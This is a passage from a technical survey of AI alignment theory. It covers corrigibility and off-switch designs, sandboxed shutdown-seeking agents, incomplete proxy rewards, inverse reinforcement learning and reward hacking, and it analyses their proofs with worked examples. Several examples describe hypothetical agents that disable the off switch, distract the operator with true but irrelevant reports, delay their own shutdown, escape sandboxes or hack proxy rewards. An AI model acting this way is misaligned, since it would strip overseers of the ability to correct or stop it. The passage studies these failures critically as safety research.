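For a single round, Nayebi proves that every optimal agent waits for approval, keeps the switch working, says only true things and has minimal impact. The first result is built into the design, which assigns +1 to waiting and sets the weights so that nothing else can compensate for losing it. That can be a sensible engineering choice, but the proof doesn't show how to recognise deference in an agent with more than three possible moves.

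Truthfulness has more content, but the theorem measures it against the true state of the world, which neither the human nor the agent can see. Checking a model's statements against retrieved documents works for general knowledge but is less useful for a claim like "I have not changed the backup system", which may not be in any document.

An agent can also distract the operator with true messages. Suppose it waits for approval while sending accurate but irrelevant reports, which lower the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.05. The agent has waited, the switch still works and every report is true. If the auxiliary goals don't include the operator's attention, the low-impact head permits the reports too. The task head then decides, and it scores waiting with the reports at 9.5 and waiting without them at 5. In the last step of Nayebi's proof, the agent chooses, from the messages that the higher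 heads permit, the one with the highest expected task utility given how the human will respond. The design can therefore select Distract, even though it excludes Disable and Press.

Soares and colleagues objected to this kind of design in general, writing that if a toaster is going to burn the bread, we shouldn't add a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. Nayebi's task head still favours fewer presses, and the other heads counteract this only in the cases their definitions cover.

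Nayebi extends the theorem to several rounds and to heads that a system has learned with some error. This requires each safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest weighted task reward. The margin for low impact is at most that head's weight, and M is more than four times that weight because the three heads above it have larger weights. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, so the agent must weight this round more than nine times as heavily as the next. Nayebi gives a limit of 1/3, but his calculation leaves out that raising the low-impact weight requires raising the weights above it. For more patient agents, he suggests clipping the rewards. Clipping them to between −K and K also limits the margins to 2K, so the condition still fails once γ reaches 1/2.

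The guarantee of a net benefit to humans over several rounds is still weaker. It holds only if the worst expected task utility in a safe round is at least as high as the best possible task utility, and even then it allows no error. The single-round guarantee is better because it allows some error whenever the safe agent does useful work.

Nayebi also proves that no program can decide for every agent whether it will ever violate his definition, although a program can efficiently check a limited number of steps. He argues that the design reduces the remaining problem to ordinary machine learning: estimating the five heads accurately. Nayebi (2026) calls corrigibility a "universally neutral" target because it doesn't require anyone to encode all of human morality. That is an advantage, but estimating deference accurately still requires defining it, and the definition covers only three moves.

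### Neutrality about length

Thornley wants agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length, and therefore none about how long they run. This avoids rewarding deference. In a 2025 paper he proves that, with some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how its actions change the probabilities of different lengths. In the off-switch example, it compares actions by what happens if the job gets finished and by what happens if it doesn't. If the job gets finished, leaving the button alone gives 10 and interfering gives 9, so the agent leaves it alone. As with utility indifference and the corrigibility transformation, this depends on interference reducing utility.

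His training method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing histories of the same length. Suppose an agent plays two episodes and can't remember the first during the second. It gets 1 for doing as well as possible at its chosen length, but only 0.5 if it chose that length last time. If it chooses the longer history with probability p, its average total is

2 − 0.5 × [p² + (1 − p)²],

which is highest at p = 0.5. No reward on single histories could make this randomising policy uniquely optimal. This reward can, because it also depends on the previous episode, which the agent has forgotten.

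In grid-world experiments from 2024, Thornley and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in worlds with a button that delays shutdown. The agents learned to choose roughly at random between a shorter and a longer run and to collect coins effectively in either, while agents with an ordinary reward settled on one length. The results show that the method can produce random choice, but Thornley relies on argument for the further claim that an agent that chooses at random will not give anything up to delay shutdown. He also argues that the method largely avoids the danger that training produces the wrong goal or an agent that only pretends to have the right one.

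Hudson objects that ignoring the probabilities of different run lengths can give too much influence to unlikely events. Suppose a plan earns 30 if the agent runs for a long time and nothing if it runs for a short time, and the long run has a probability of 1%. An agent that gives both lengths equal weight values the plan at 15 and prefers it to a certain 10, although the plan's expected value is 0.3. Thornley maintains that neutral agents can still be useful.

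The design excludes a recognisable kind of behaviour, because an agent that uses resources to delay its shutdown doesn't meet the criterion. The difficulty is now how to define the "length" of an agent's history. If an agent starts a copy of itself and then shuts down, somebody has to decide whether its history has ended.

### Measuring the operator's influence

In 2024, Max Harms tried to define corrigibility by how much power an agent leaves to the people it serves. In simplified form, his measure compares how well the outcome suits a person when they act on their own values with how well it would suit them if they acted on different ones. If the two are equal, what the person wants makes no difference.

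Suppose the operator is equally likely to want Done or Off, and tries to press the button only when they want Off. An outcome is worth 1 if it matches what they want and 0 otherwise. Under Leave, the operator always gets what they want, but would get it only half the time if they acted on randomly chosen values, so the measure is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Distract scores 0.05, while Disable and Press score 0. The measure ranks Leave first and gives distraction a low score, even though its definition doesn't refer to Leave or list forbidden methods.

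An agent can also raise the measure by lowering the number subtracted. Suppose the agent sets a trap that harms the operator, scored as −100, whenever the outcome isn't what they want. An operator who acts on their own values never triggers it, so the first number stays at 1. The second falls to 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 100 = −49.5, and the measure rises to 50.5. Harms called his formula "faux" from the start, and in 2025 he published a criticism of his wider proposal that treats the formula as seriously flawed. Even a repaired version would need a definition of the operator's values and a way to choose the alternatives.

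### An agent that wants to be switched off

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, drops the requirement that an agent shouldn't seek its own shutdown. His agent's main goal is to be shut down, as in the design that Goldstein defends. It does useful work only because it can't reach the off switch itself. It works either because the work is a secondary goal or because people promise to switch it off in return.

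The agent sits inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments), with the switch between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, but the inner one is deliberately weak, so that any dangerous ability would also let the agent out of it. For example, if unrestricted web access is dangerous, a single visit to a particular website could open the inner sandbox. If the danger is manipulation, the agent could get out by solving puzzles about what other people think, as long as the puzzles are easier than manipulating someone.

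In the off-switch example, an agent whose goal is Off will use Provoke if it can't reach Press, so the sandbox must ensure that any agent capable of Provoke can already reach Press.

Conitzer gives an informal theorem that people who use this design will never create a dangerous AI. It describes each AI by a list of its ability levels and assumes that for every dangerous AI:

- some lower set of abilities is enough to escape the inner sandbox;
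- people will first test an AI whose abilities lie between the two;
- that AI will escape and press the switch immediately;
- people will then stop building stronger ones.

The assumptions already contain the conclusion, so the proof is almost immediate. If the only exit requires hacking skill, an AI that can't hack but is very persuasive could be dangerous and still be stuck inside. The first assumption is then false, so the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem leaves "dangerous" undefined, so the designer has to anticipate every dangerous ability and build an exit for each one.

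Conitzer acknowledges this, and says the exercise is meant to show how hard a foolproof arrangement would be. He also worries that companies would respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again. An AI previously trained to complete every task might delay its shutdown to finish the secondary one, and could make large changes to the world in the meantime. People might also come to depend on an AI that eventually reaches the switch.

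He proposes the design as an addition to other safety methods. It could help in that role even if the list of exits is incomplete, because an AI may develop an anticipated ability before an unanticipated one.

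## Criteria that require every valued feature to be included

Conitzer's design needs a complete list of dangerous abilities. A popular requirement for reward functions also demands completeness, in that they must include everything people value. This requirement seems reasonable because a capable agent may sacrifice whatever its reward function leaves out.

### What happens to an omitted feature

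In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world by a list of features, each with a lowest possible value. People's true utility rises with every feature, as does a cost function, and limited resources make some combinations infeasible. The agent maximises a proxy that rises with some of the features and ignores the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every ignored feature ends up at its minimum.

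The proof is by contradiction. If an ignored feature were still above its minimum in the final state, the agent could lower it a little without affecting the proxy and use the freed resources to raise a feature that the proxy counts. This would increase the proxy, so the agent could not have finished maximising it.

Their main example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose they start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the system maximises a proxy, revenue plus engagement. If it raises these two together and lowers the other two together, true utility rises to its maximum of 20, when all four equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, below where it started, when the four reach 7.07, 7.07,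 0 and 0.

The proof depends on every ignored feature using up resources. If diversity cost nothing, the system would have no reason to reduce it. (In the example, zero must also be the minimum, because squares make negative values costly too.)

The theorem leaves open whether the final state is worse than the initial one. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses a smaller example to examine this. People value happiness x and beauty y equally, so true utility is x + y. Neither can be negative, and the feasible states satisfy

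2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

An agent that maximises x alone lowers y to 0, which leaves 2ˣ = 19 and x = 4.25. If the world started at (3, 3), its true utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started at (2, 2), true utility rises from 4 to 4.25, even though the agent ignored beauty.

### When the omission does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell answer the question with a condition that Neth calls Compactness. For every number u, the states that the cost function permits and whose true utility is at least u must form a compact set, which here means a set that includes its boundary and doesn't go on forever in any direction. This set can include states below the features' minimums. They prove that the condition holds if and only if every incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm, given a low enough minimum for an ignored feature. In Neth's example, if beauty could fall to −10, the agent would push x to 4.32 and true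 utility would end at −5.68. If beauty could fall to −100, true utility would end at about −96.

Neth thinks that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it concerns what would happen if the minimums were lower. His example satisfies it, yet an agent that starts at (2, 2) makes things better. It is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose we replace x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), which ranks states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. Maximising x from (3, 3) still lowers true utility, from 0.998 to 0.986. But now every state has a utility above 0, however low beauty falls, so the set for u = 0 is unbounded and Compactness fails.

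He proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one ignored feature is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** at least one ignored feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state that has this feature at its minimum is worse than the present.

Given Minimal Balance, the agent's final state can't be the best one. In the example, the best state has x and y both at 3.32 and a true utility of 6.64, and ignoring beauty leaves utility 2.40 lower. If measuring beauty and including it in the reward would reduce utility by more than that, maximising x would be the better choice. Actual Balance implies that the agent eventually makes things worse than they are now. It holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2), where the present state has a utility of 4 and a world without beauty can have a utility of 4.25.

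These conditions fit the cases better, but Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion it supports. The theorem establishes that the ignored feature ends at its minimum, and Actual Balance adds that any such state is worse than the present. The condition can fail, so it isn't vacuous. But checking it requires comparing the present with every such state, using the true utility function that nobody could write down. Neth defends the condition by arguing that the world is already somewhat balanced, which is plausible for features that matter a great deal. His results also concern only the long run, and he acknowledges that they don't show how soon the harm begins.

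Another of his examples shows that a reward can omit a valued feature without reducing the true utility achieved. Suppose the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Maximising y leads to (0, 5), which also maximises true utility. A criterion that requires the proxy to include every valued feature would reject this one because it omits x.

### A dilemma for anyone who writes a reward

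Neth concludes that anyone who applies decision theory faces a dilemma. A broad utility function, which responds to everything people care about, is too complicated to write down. People can write down a narrow one, such as a function of money, but maximising it eventually does harm if the balance conditions hold.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is to require the agent to keep all the ignored features constant, so that true utility rises with the proxy. In Neth's example, an agent that has to keep beauty at 3 can raise happiness to 3.58, for a total of 6.58, which is nearly the best possible. The second is for people to keep changing the proxy, so that at each moment it includes only the features whose improvement brings the most and the least utility for the resources it uses, while the agent keeps the others constant. They prove that this process reaches the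 best state, given Compactness and some smoothness assumptions. Neth objects that both remedies require people to monitor features that they left out of the proxy because they couldn't measure them.

He has more sympathy for a modest version, in which people stop the agent when things start getting worse and then write a better proxy. But the harm may be slow to appear or have some other cause, and the agent has to let people stop it.

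Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, estimate how much a safe reward function would have to contain. They consider a very capable agent that knows its environment and maximises a proxy. For the result to be at least as good as a safety threshold V, the proxy must carry at least

(1/p) × [V log₂(V/W) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − W))]

bits of information about what people want. W is roughly the value that the agent would produce if its reward had nothing to do with people's wishes. The other quantity, p, describes the outcome that is easiest to bring about on purpose, and is the average probability that a capable agent could do so. If V = 0.5, W = 0.01 and p is one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is less than many photographs. If p is one in a trillion, it is about 290 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues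 expect the real requirement to be far larger, since they suppose that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and that a safe reward might have to cover millions or billions of them.

The theorem assumes that people's rating of one outcome carries no information about their rating of any other. Real ratings are related, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most blackouts. A second version of the theorem allows for groups of outcomes that people rate alike, with p as the chance of reaching a group. If p is one in a hundred, the bound falls to 233 bits. Marklund and colleagues reply that similar outcomes tend to be impossible for the same reasons, so a group may be almost as hard to reach as any one of its members. The size of the requirement therefore depends on how regular human preferences are, which the theorem takes as given.

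### Including every feature

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines rewards that include every feature people value and increase with each one. The paper calls such a reward a tradeoff proxy, because it can differ from true utility only in how much of one feature it trades for another.

The theorem uses the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible states (and limits of feasible states) in which no feature can improve without another getting worse. If the feasible region is bounded, some tradeoff proxy leads a powerful agent to a true utility of η or less exactly when some state on the frontier has a true utility of η or less. So the frontier state with the lowest true utility is the best state for some reward that counts everything people value.

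The easy half of the proof shows that an agent with a tradeoff proxy always ends up on the frontier, because otherwise it could improve one feature without worsening another. For the other half, Cross and colleagues take any state on the frontier and construct a reward whose contour line through that state touches the feasible region only there.

For example, let the feasible states satisfy a² + b² ≤ 1 with neither feature negative, and let true utility be 2a + b.

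| The agent maximises | Final state (a, b) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | (0.89, 0.45) | 2.24 |
| a + b | (0.71, 0.71) | 2.12 |
| a + 2b | (0.45, 0.89) | 1.79 |
| a + 10b | (0.10, 1.00) | 1.19 |
| a + 100b | (0.01, 1.00) | 1.02 |
| a³/4 + b | (0, 1) | 1 |
| b alone | (0, 1) | 1 |

As the weights get more extreme, true utility approaches 1. The reward a³/4 + b increases with both features, but the agent gives up all of a, because near a = 0 the cubed term grows more slowly than b falls. Including a in this reward therefore does no more good than leaving it out. But modest errors in the weights reduce true utility only modestly. For example, an agent that weights the two features equally still achieves 95% of the best result.

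The off-switch example has the same problem. Suppose people value a finished job at 10 and the operator's control at w. Count control as 1 under Leave, 0.1 under Distract (which cuts the chance of a press to a tenth) and 0 under Disable and Press. Leave is then worth 5 + w, Distract 9.5 + 0.1w, Disable 10 and Press 0. Any positive w puts control in the reward, but, like the earlier bonus for choosing Leave, w must be more than half the value of the job (here, above 5) to stop the agent from choosing Disable.

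The requirement excludes some outcomes. In the table's example, the worst feasible state is (0, 0), with a true utility of 0, and no tradeoff proxy leads the agent there. But how much the requirement excludes depends on the shape of the feasible region. If the agent must spend a fixed budget, so that a + b = 1 in every feasible state, then every state is on the frontier and is optimal for some tradeoff proxy. The criterion "the final state is optimal for some reward that increases with every valued feature" is therefore vacuous in this case.

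Listing more features makes the criterion weaker. Imagine 1,000 possible outcomes with the value of each feature drawn independently at random. The average number on the frontier is:

| Valued features | Outcomes on the frontier, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 10 | 765 |

An outcome fails the criterion only if another outcome is better on every feature, which becomes rare as the list of features grows. Real features often improve together, which would reduce the number of outcomes that pass. Even so, adding features to make an agent safer also makes the criterion easier to meet, unless the definition also specifies their weights.

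### Rewards that are wrong about a few states

Cross and colleagues also consider rewards that match people's ratings of nearly every state. Their example is a railway junction with two switches and two trains. People rate three of the four possible settings 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and rate the fourth, which causes a crash, 0. A reward that matches the first three ratings but gives the crash 1 is wrong about only one state, yet an agent that maximises it will crash the trains. With 20 switches there would be 1,048,576 settings, and a reward could match people's ratings of all but one and still lead an agent to cause a crash.

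A reward that meets the training standard but guarantees the worst outcome provably exists whenever the number of states is finite, people don't rate all of them the same, no state has a perfect rating of 1, and training allows at least one mistake. If people rate k states as perfect and use at least three different ratings, a reward must be wrong about at least k + 1 states to guarantee the worst outcome. It has to underrate every perfect state, or the agent could still choose one of them. When states vary continuously, no training standard short of perfection rules out such a reward. However small the permitted errors and however rare the larger ones, some reward meets the standard and has a narrow spike at the state people like least.

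These are existence results, like the theorem about the frontier. Cross and colleagues stress that the results don't show how likely training is to produce such a reward, and they describe the reward with the spike as not particularly natural.

A rough calculation suggests that a less extreme failure could be common. Suppose people's ratings of a million states are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. The reward matches these ratings for 99% of the states and is a random number between 0 and 1 for the other 10,000. About 1,000 of the random numbers will be above 0.9, so the state with the highest reward is almost certainly one with a wrong reward. On average, people would rate that state 0.45, the same as a state picked at random. The agent is very unlikely to choose the worst state, but on average it loses about half of the available value.

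The errors matter much less if the agent doesn't maximise. Cross and colleagues recommend research on quantilizers, a design by Jessica Taylor in which the agent picks at random from a top fraction of its options. In the same example, an agent that picks from the top 5% chooses a wrongly rated state only about 3% of the time, and the average true rating of its choices is 0.87. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, any positive amount of information about what people want is enough for some proxy to improve on an uninformed policy, as long as the agent stays close enough to that policy. However, such an agent forgoes outcomes that only strong optimisation could reach.

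### Learning the weights from behaviour

If nobody can write down the weights, an AI system may be able to infer them from what people do. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out this problem, called inverse reinforcement learning, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

Sometimes we can work out the relative weights a person gives to features from what they choose. In the example with a² + b² ≤ 1, if we know that a person's utility is a weighted sum of a and b and that they always choose the best state, we can infer from their choice of (0.89, 0.45) that the weights are in the ratio 2 to 1. In the off-switch example, if the same sort of person chooses Leave, we can infer only that w is at least 5.

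The general problem of inferring a reward from behaviour has too many solutions, including a reward of zero for everything, which fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell characterised the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal, and early methods chose the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. But if the reward can depend on the action and must lie between −1 and 1, the largest margin in a one-step problem comes from a rescaled lookup reward, which gives 1 for the observed action and −1 for any other. To learn anything useful, the designer has to limit what the reward can depend on by choosing a feature set before seeing the data.

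### When people make mistakes

The problem gets harder if people don't always choose what is best for them. Suppose someone chooses (0.71, 0.71) in the quarter-circle example. They might value a and b equally, or their true weights might be 2 and 1 and they might consistently overrate b by a factor of two. Their choices are the same in both cases, but a helpful assistant would steer them towards a different state in each case.

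Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a pair of a reward function and a planner. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, so it represents all of the person's skill and bias. A pair fits the evidence if its planner turns its reward function into the policy the person follows. They assume that the observer already knows this policy completely, so more data on it can't help.

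Any reward function at all then fits any policy, because the planner could be one that ignores its input and always produces that policy. Here are five pairs that fit a person who chooses Leave in the off-switch example, with the control feature defined as before:

| Planner | Reward function | What an assistant that maximises this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| chooses the highest reward | 10 for the job, 6 for control | Leave |
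| chooses the lowest reward | −10 for the job, −6 for control | Press |
| chooses the highest reward | 1 for Leave, otherwise 0 | Leave |
| chooses the lowest reward | −1 for Leave, otherwise 0 | anything except Leave |
| always leaves the button alone | 0 for everything | anything |

Preferring the simplest pair doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by program length. A program for the simplest pair that fits becomes a program for the person's policy if we add an instruction to run the planner on the reward function. Another short instruction turns that policy into its lookup reward. The pair with the lookup reward is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.

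In the earlier maze example, simplicity favoured a planning program over a list of moves. But a lookup reward function can contain that program and reward the robot for following its plan. A length penalty doesn't determine which part of the program is the goal and which is the planner.

Reversing both parts of a pair also adds almost no complexity, so simplicity can't even distinguish a person's reward function from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with mostly qualitative support, that the pair we would consider correct is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. For example, seeing irrelevant numbers changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

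One reply is that program length depends on the language, and in a suitable language the correct pair would be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but finding that language would mean building the answer into it. Another reply is to ask people what they want. But their answers are also behaviour, so we would have to assume that they are sincere and well informed, and answers can change with the order of the questions.

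A better reply is that a few weak assumptions may be enough. Assuming that people tend to do better than chance at getting what they want excludes the pairs with reversed planners. Armstrong and Mindermann are hopeful about this approach, and they call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake and can't come from observation alone. Humans often agree when they judge one another's preferences, so they must already share some of these assumptions. But assuming that people do better than chance doesn't exclude the lookup reward, since the person in the third row of the table gets exactly what they want. Excluding it requires a restriction on what people can care about, which is again a choice of features.

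### What behaviour can identify

Most current methods assume much the same kind of imperfection as the goal-directedness measure MEG. A person in state s chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q is the action's long-run value. Economists use nearly the same model to study consumers. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that they face the same obstacle, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

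In this model, the reward log π(a|s), the logarithm of the observed probability of each action, fits any behaviour that gives every action some chance. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) includes a proof. With this reward, every state is worth the same to the person, so the future has no influence and they choose each action exactly as often as observed. It does for people who randomise what the lookup reward does for those who don't. The full set of rewards that fit, as given in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is

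r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v in the next state),

where v can be any function of the state (with a value of zero at the end if the problem has one).

Suppose a traveller takes Road 1 to town A 80% of the time and Road 2 to town B 20% of the time. Let x be how much more they like Road 1 than Road 2, and let y be how much more they like being in A than in B, after discounting. The model implies that x + y = log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The traveller's choices determine only this sum, so we can't tell from them how much of the preference is for the road and how much is for the town.

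The difference matters if builders reroute the roads so that Road 1 goes to B. A traveller who cares only about the road will still take Road 1 80% of the time, while one who cares only about the town will take it 20% of the time. If we observe that the traveller now takes Road 1 60% of the time, then x − y = log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so x = 0.90 and y = 0.49. Rawat and Rust report the general result that two sufficiently different environments identify the reward up to a constant.

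This resolves the ambiguity only if the model of the person is right. If the traveller hasn't noticed the new road signs, the same equations give the wrong values. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, where the planner is unknown, watching the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help.

When no second environment is available, researchers add a convention. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes one from econometrics and one from machine learning. In the example, we could set the value of both towns to zero. This gives the unique answer x = 1.39 but predicts that the traveller will ignore the rerouting. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* instead favours rewards that are sparse or have a simple matrix structure, which is in effect a guess about what goals look like. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with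 Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), if people don't behave as the model assumes, the procedure still returns a well-defined reward, but it may not be theirs.

Mistaken perceptions cause a similar problem. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) compares agents that learn which of several options pays best. For example, a gambler might play a slot machine that pays out half the time but misperceive 40% of the losses as wins. This gambler perceives a win 70% of the time and so behaves exactly like a gambler with accurate perceptions whose machine pays out 70% of the time. An observer who sees only their actions can't tell them apart, although one who tests the machines can.

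Some researchers try to learn something weaker than the true reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses between players as the true reward does, and finds that even this can be impossible if the data come from a single fixed pair of policies.

Learning preferences from behaviour has worked better in practice than these results might suggest. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. It had to balance factors such as traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, but it advised on journeys similar to those in its data, and a criterion for a powerful agent has to cover less familiar situations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, besides the ambiguity in the formula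 above, behaviour leaves the reward completely undetermined in situations that the behaviour never reaches. A single wrong rating in those situations could also go unnoticed until a capable agent found it.

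## Criteria that only useless agents can meet

A single wrong rating can lead a capable agent to disaster, which is a reason to demand a proxy that never becomes harmful to people, however hard an agent optimises it. This demand isn't vacuous, but it is easy to make it so strict that only useless agents can meet it. TurnTrout's agent that accepts correction towards every policy was one example, because only a constant reward produces it. Another is the unhackability of Skalse and colleagues, mentioned in the first section.

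### Unhackable rewards

Two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if they rank some pair of those policies in opposite ways, and unhackable otherwise. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean. Suppose people value each clean room at 1, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, not the kitchen. The robot has eight deterministic policies, and the proxy never gives the worse of two policies a higher reward, so the two reward functions are unhackable. (The omitted-feature theorems of the previous section don't apply, because cleaning one room doesn't use up anything needed to clean another.) A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

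Even the first proxy is hackable if the robot can randomise. Cleaning the attic and kitchen has a true value of 2 and a proxy value of 1. Cleaning all three rooms with probability 7/12, and none otherwise, has a lower true value (1.75) but a higher proxy value (1.17).

The same trick works against every pair of rewards unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Suppose that a pair is unhackable and neither reward is constant. Some policy must then be best under both rewards, because otherwise they would rank a best policy for one and a best policy for the other in opposite ways. Similarly, some policy is worst under both. Rescale the rewards so that the best policy has value 1 and the worst has value 0. Take any other policy, with value α under the true reward and β under the proxy. If α and β differ, let the agent follow the best policy with probability (α + β)/2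 and the worst one otherwise. This mixture has value (α + β)/2 under both rewards, which lies between α and β, so the two rewards rank it and the original policy in opposite ways. That contradicts unhackability, so α must equal β for every policy, and the proxy is the true reward on a different scale.

In longer problems, the agent has to randomise once at the start and remember the result, which it can't do if its choices depend only on the current state. For such agents, Skalse and colleagues treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. If a policy takes every action with some probability, its point can shift slightly in any direction. Unless the two rewards have the same contour surface through that point, some small shift improves one reward and worsens the other. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent this, because these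 sets still leave room for small shifts.

A non-trivial unhackable proxy can exist when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues find one by gradually changing the true reward into its opposite, along a path that avoids constant rewards. Two policies have to tie before their ranking can reverse, so the reward at the first tie doesn't contradict the true reward, but it isn't equivalent to it. They state this result for any finite set in which two policies behave differently, but it requires at least three policies whose points don't all lie on one line. With only two policies, a non-constant proxy either agrees with the true reward or contradicts it.

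They call their definition "arguably too strict", mainly because it is symmetric. A change that lowers the proxy reward and raises the true reward counts against the pair, even though an agent that optimises the proxy has little reason to make it. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to come across a solution to climate change.

### Proxies that only have to correlate

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a weaker definition. It starts from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving that the designer has in mind. A reward function counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In one of the paper's simulations, average speed is a proxy for short commutes because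 the two are correlated when people drive normally. An agent that maximises average speed blocks the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway flows freely while everyone else waits.

This definition admits many useful proxies, but its result depends on the base policy. In the off-switch example, suppose that people value a finished job at 10 and the operator's control at 8. With control measured as in the previous section, Leave is worth 13, Distract 10.3, Disable 10 and Press 0. If the proxy is the chance of finishing the job, the agent chooses Disable.

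| Base policy | Correlation | True reward of base policy | True reward of Disable | Reward hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each action 25% of the time | 0.74 | 8.3 | 10 | no |
| Leave 70%, the others 10% each | 0.46 | 11.1 | 10 | yes |

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much an agent improves on the base policy:

true gain / σ ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ′ − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

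Here σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy. The number χ² measures how much the agent differs from the base policy in how often it visits each state and takes each action there. For an agent that always takes the same action in a one-step problem, χ² is 1/q − 1, where q is the probability that the base policy takes that action. In the second row, always choosing Disable gives χ² = 9, which makes the bound negative.

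If the agent instead maximises the expression in brackets, it chooses Leave about 60% of the time, Disable 21% and Distract 19%, and never chooses Press. Its true reward is 11.9, which improves on the base policy. But it disables the button twice as often as the base policy does, because the improvement comes from giving up Press. An author who objects to Disable itself needs a separate requirement.

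The bound is always zero for an agent that copies the base policy. For any correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where the bound is never above zero, even though some policy does better than the base policy on both rewards. An agent that requires a guarantee in that environment has to copy the base policy, and so misses the improvement.

Their experiments are more encouraging. They trained agents on proxies in four realistic settings and a small gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes. The usual penalty, KL divergence, compares how the agent and the base policy choose actions in each state. Their penalty uses χ² divergence and compares the states the two visit and the actions they take there. The table gives median true rewards; higher is better.

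| Setting | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | Usual penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not trained |
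| tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every agent did worse than the base policy without a penalty and better than it with the χ² penalty. In the pandemic simulation, though, the penalised agent achieved only about a tenth of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. The results also use whichever penalty strength gave the highest true reward, and a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose it that way. For the language model, the "true" reward was a larger reward model, which Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on because with enough optimisation the language model could hack it too.

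### Penalties for side effects

A designer who can't list everything people value might instead penalise an agent for changing the world more than its job requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the current state with a baseline state and subtract a multiple of the difference from the agent's reward. They measure the difference by relative reachability, which is the average over all states s of

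max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0).

In the simplest version, R(x, s) is 1 if the agent can get from x to s and 0 otherwise. Another version gives lower values to states that take longer to reach.

Suppose a room contains two vases, each intact or broken, so it has four possible states. At first the agent can reach all four. After breaking one vase it can reach two, so the penalty is 1/2, and after breaking both it can reach one, so the penalty is 3/4. A simpler measure that depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline gives a penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other.

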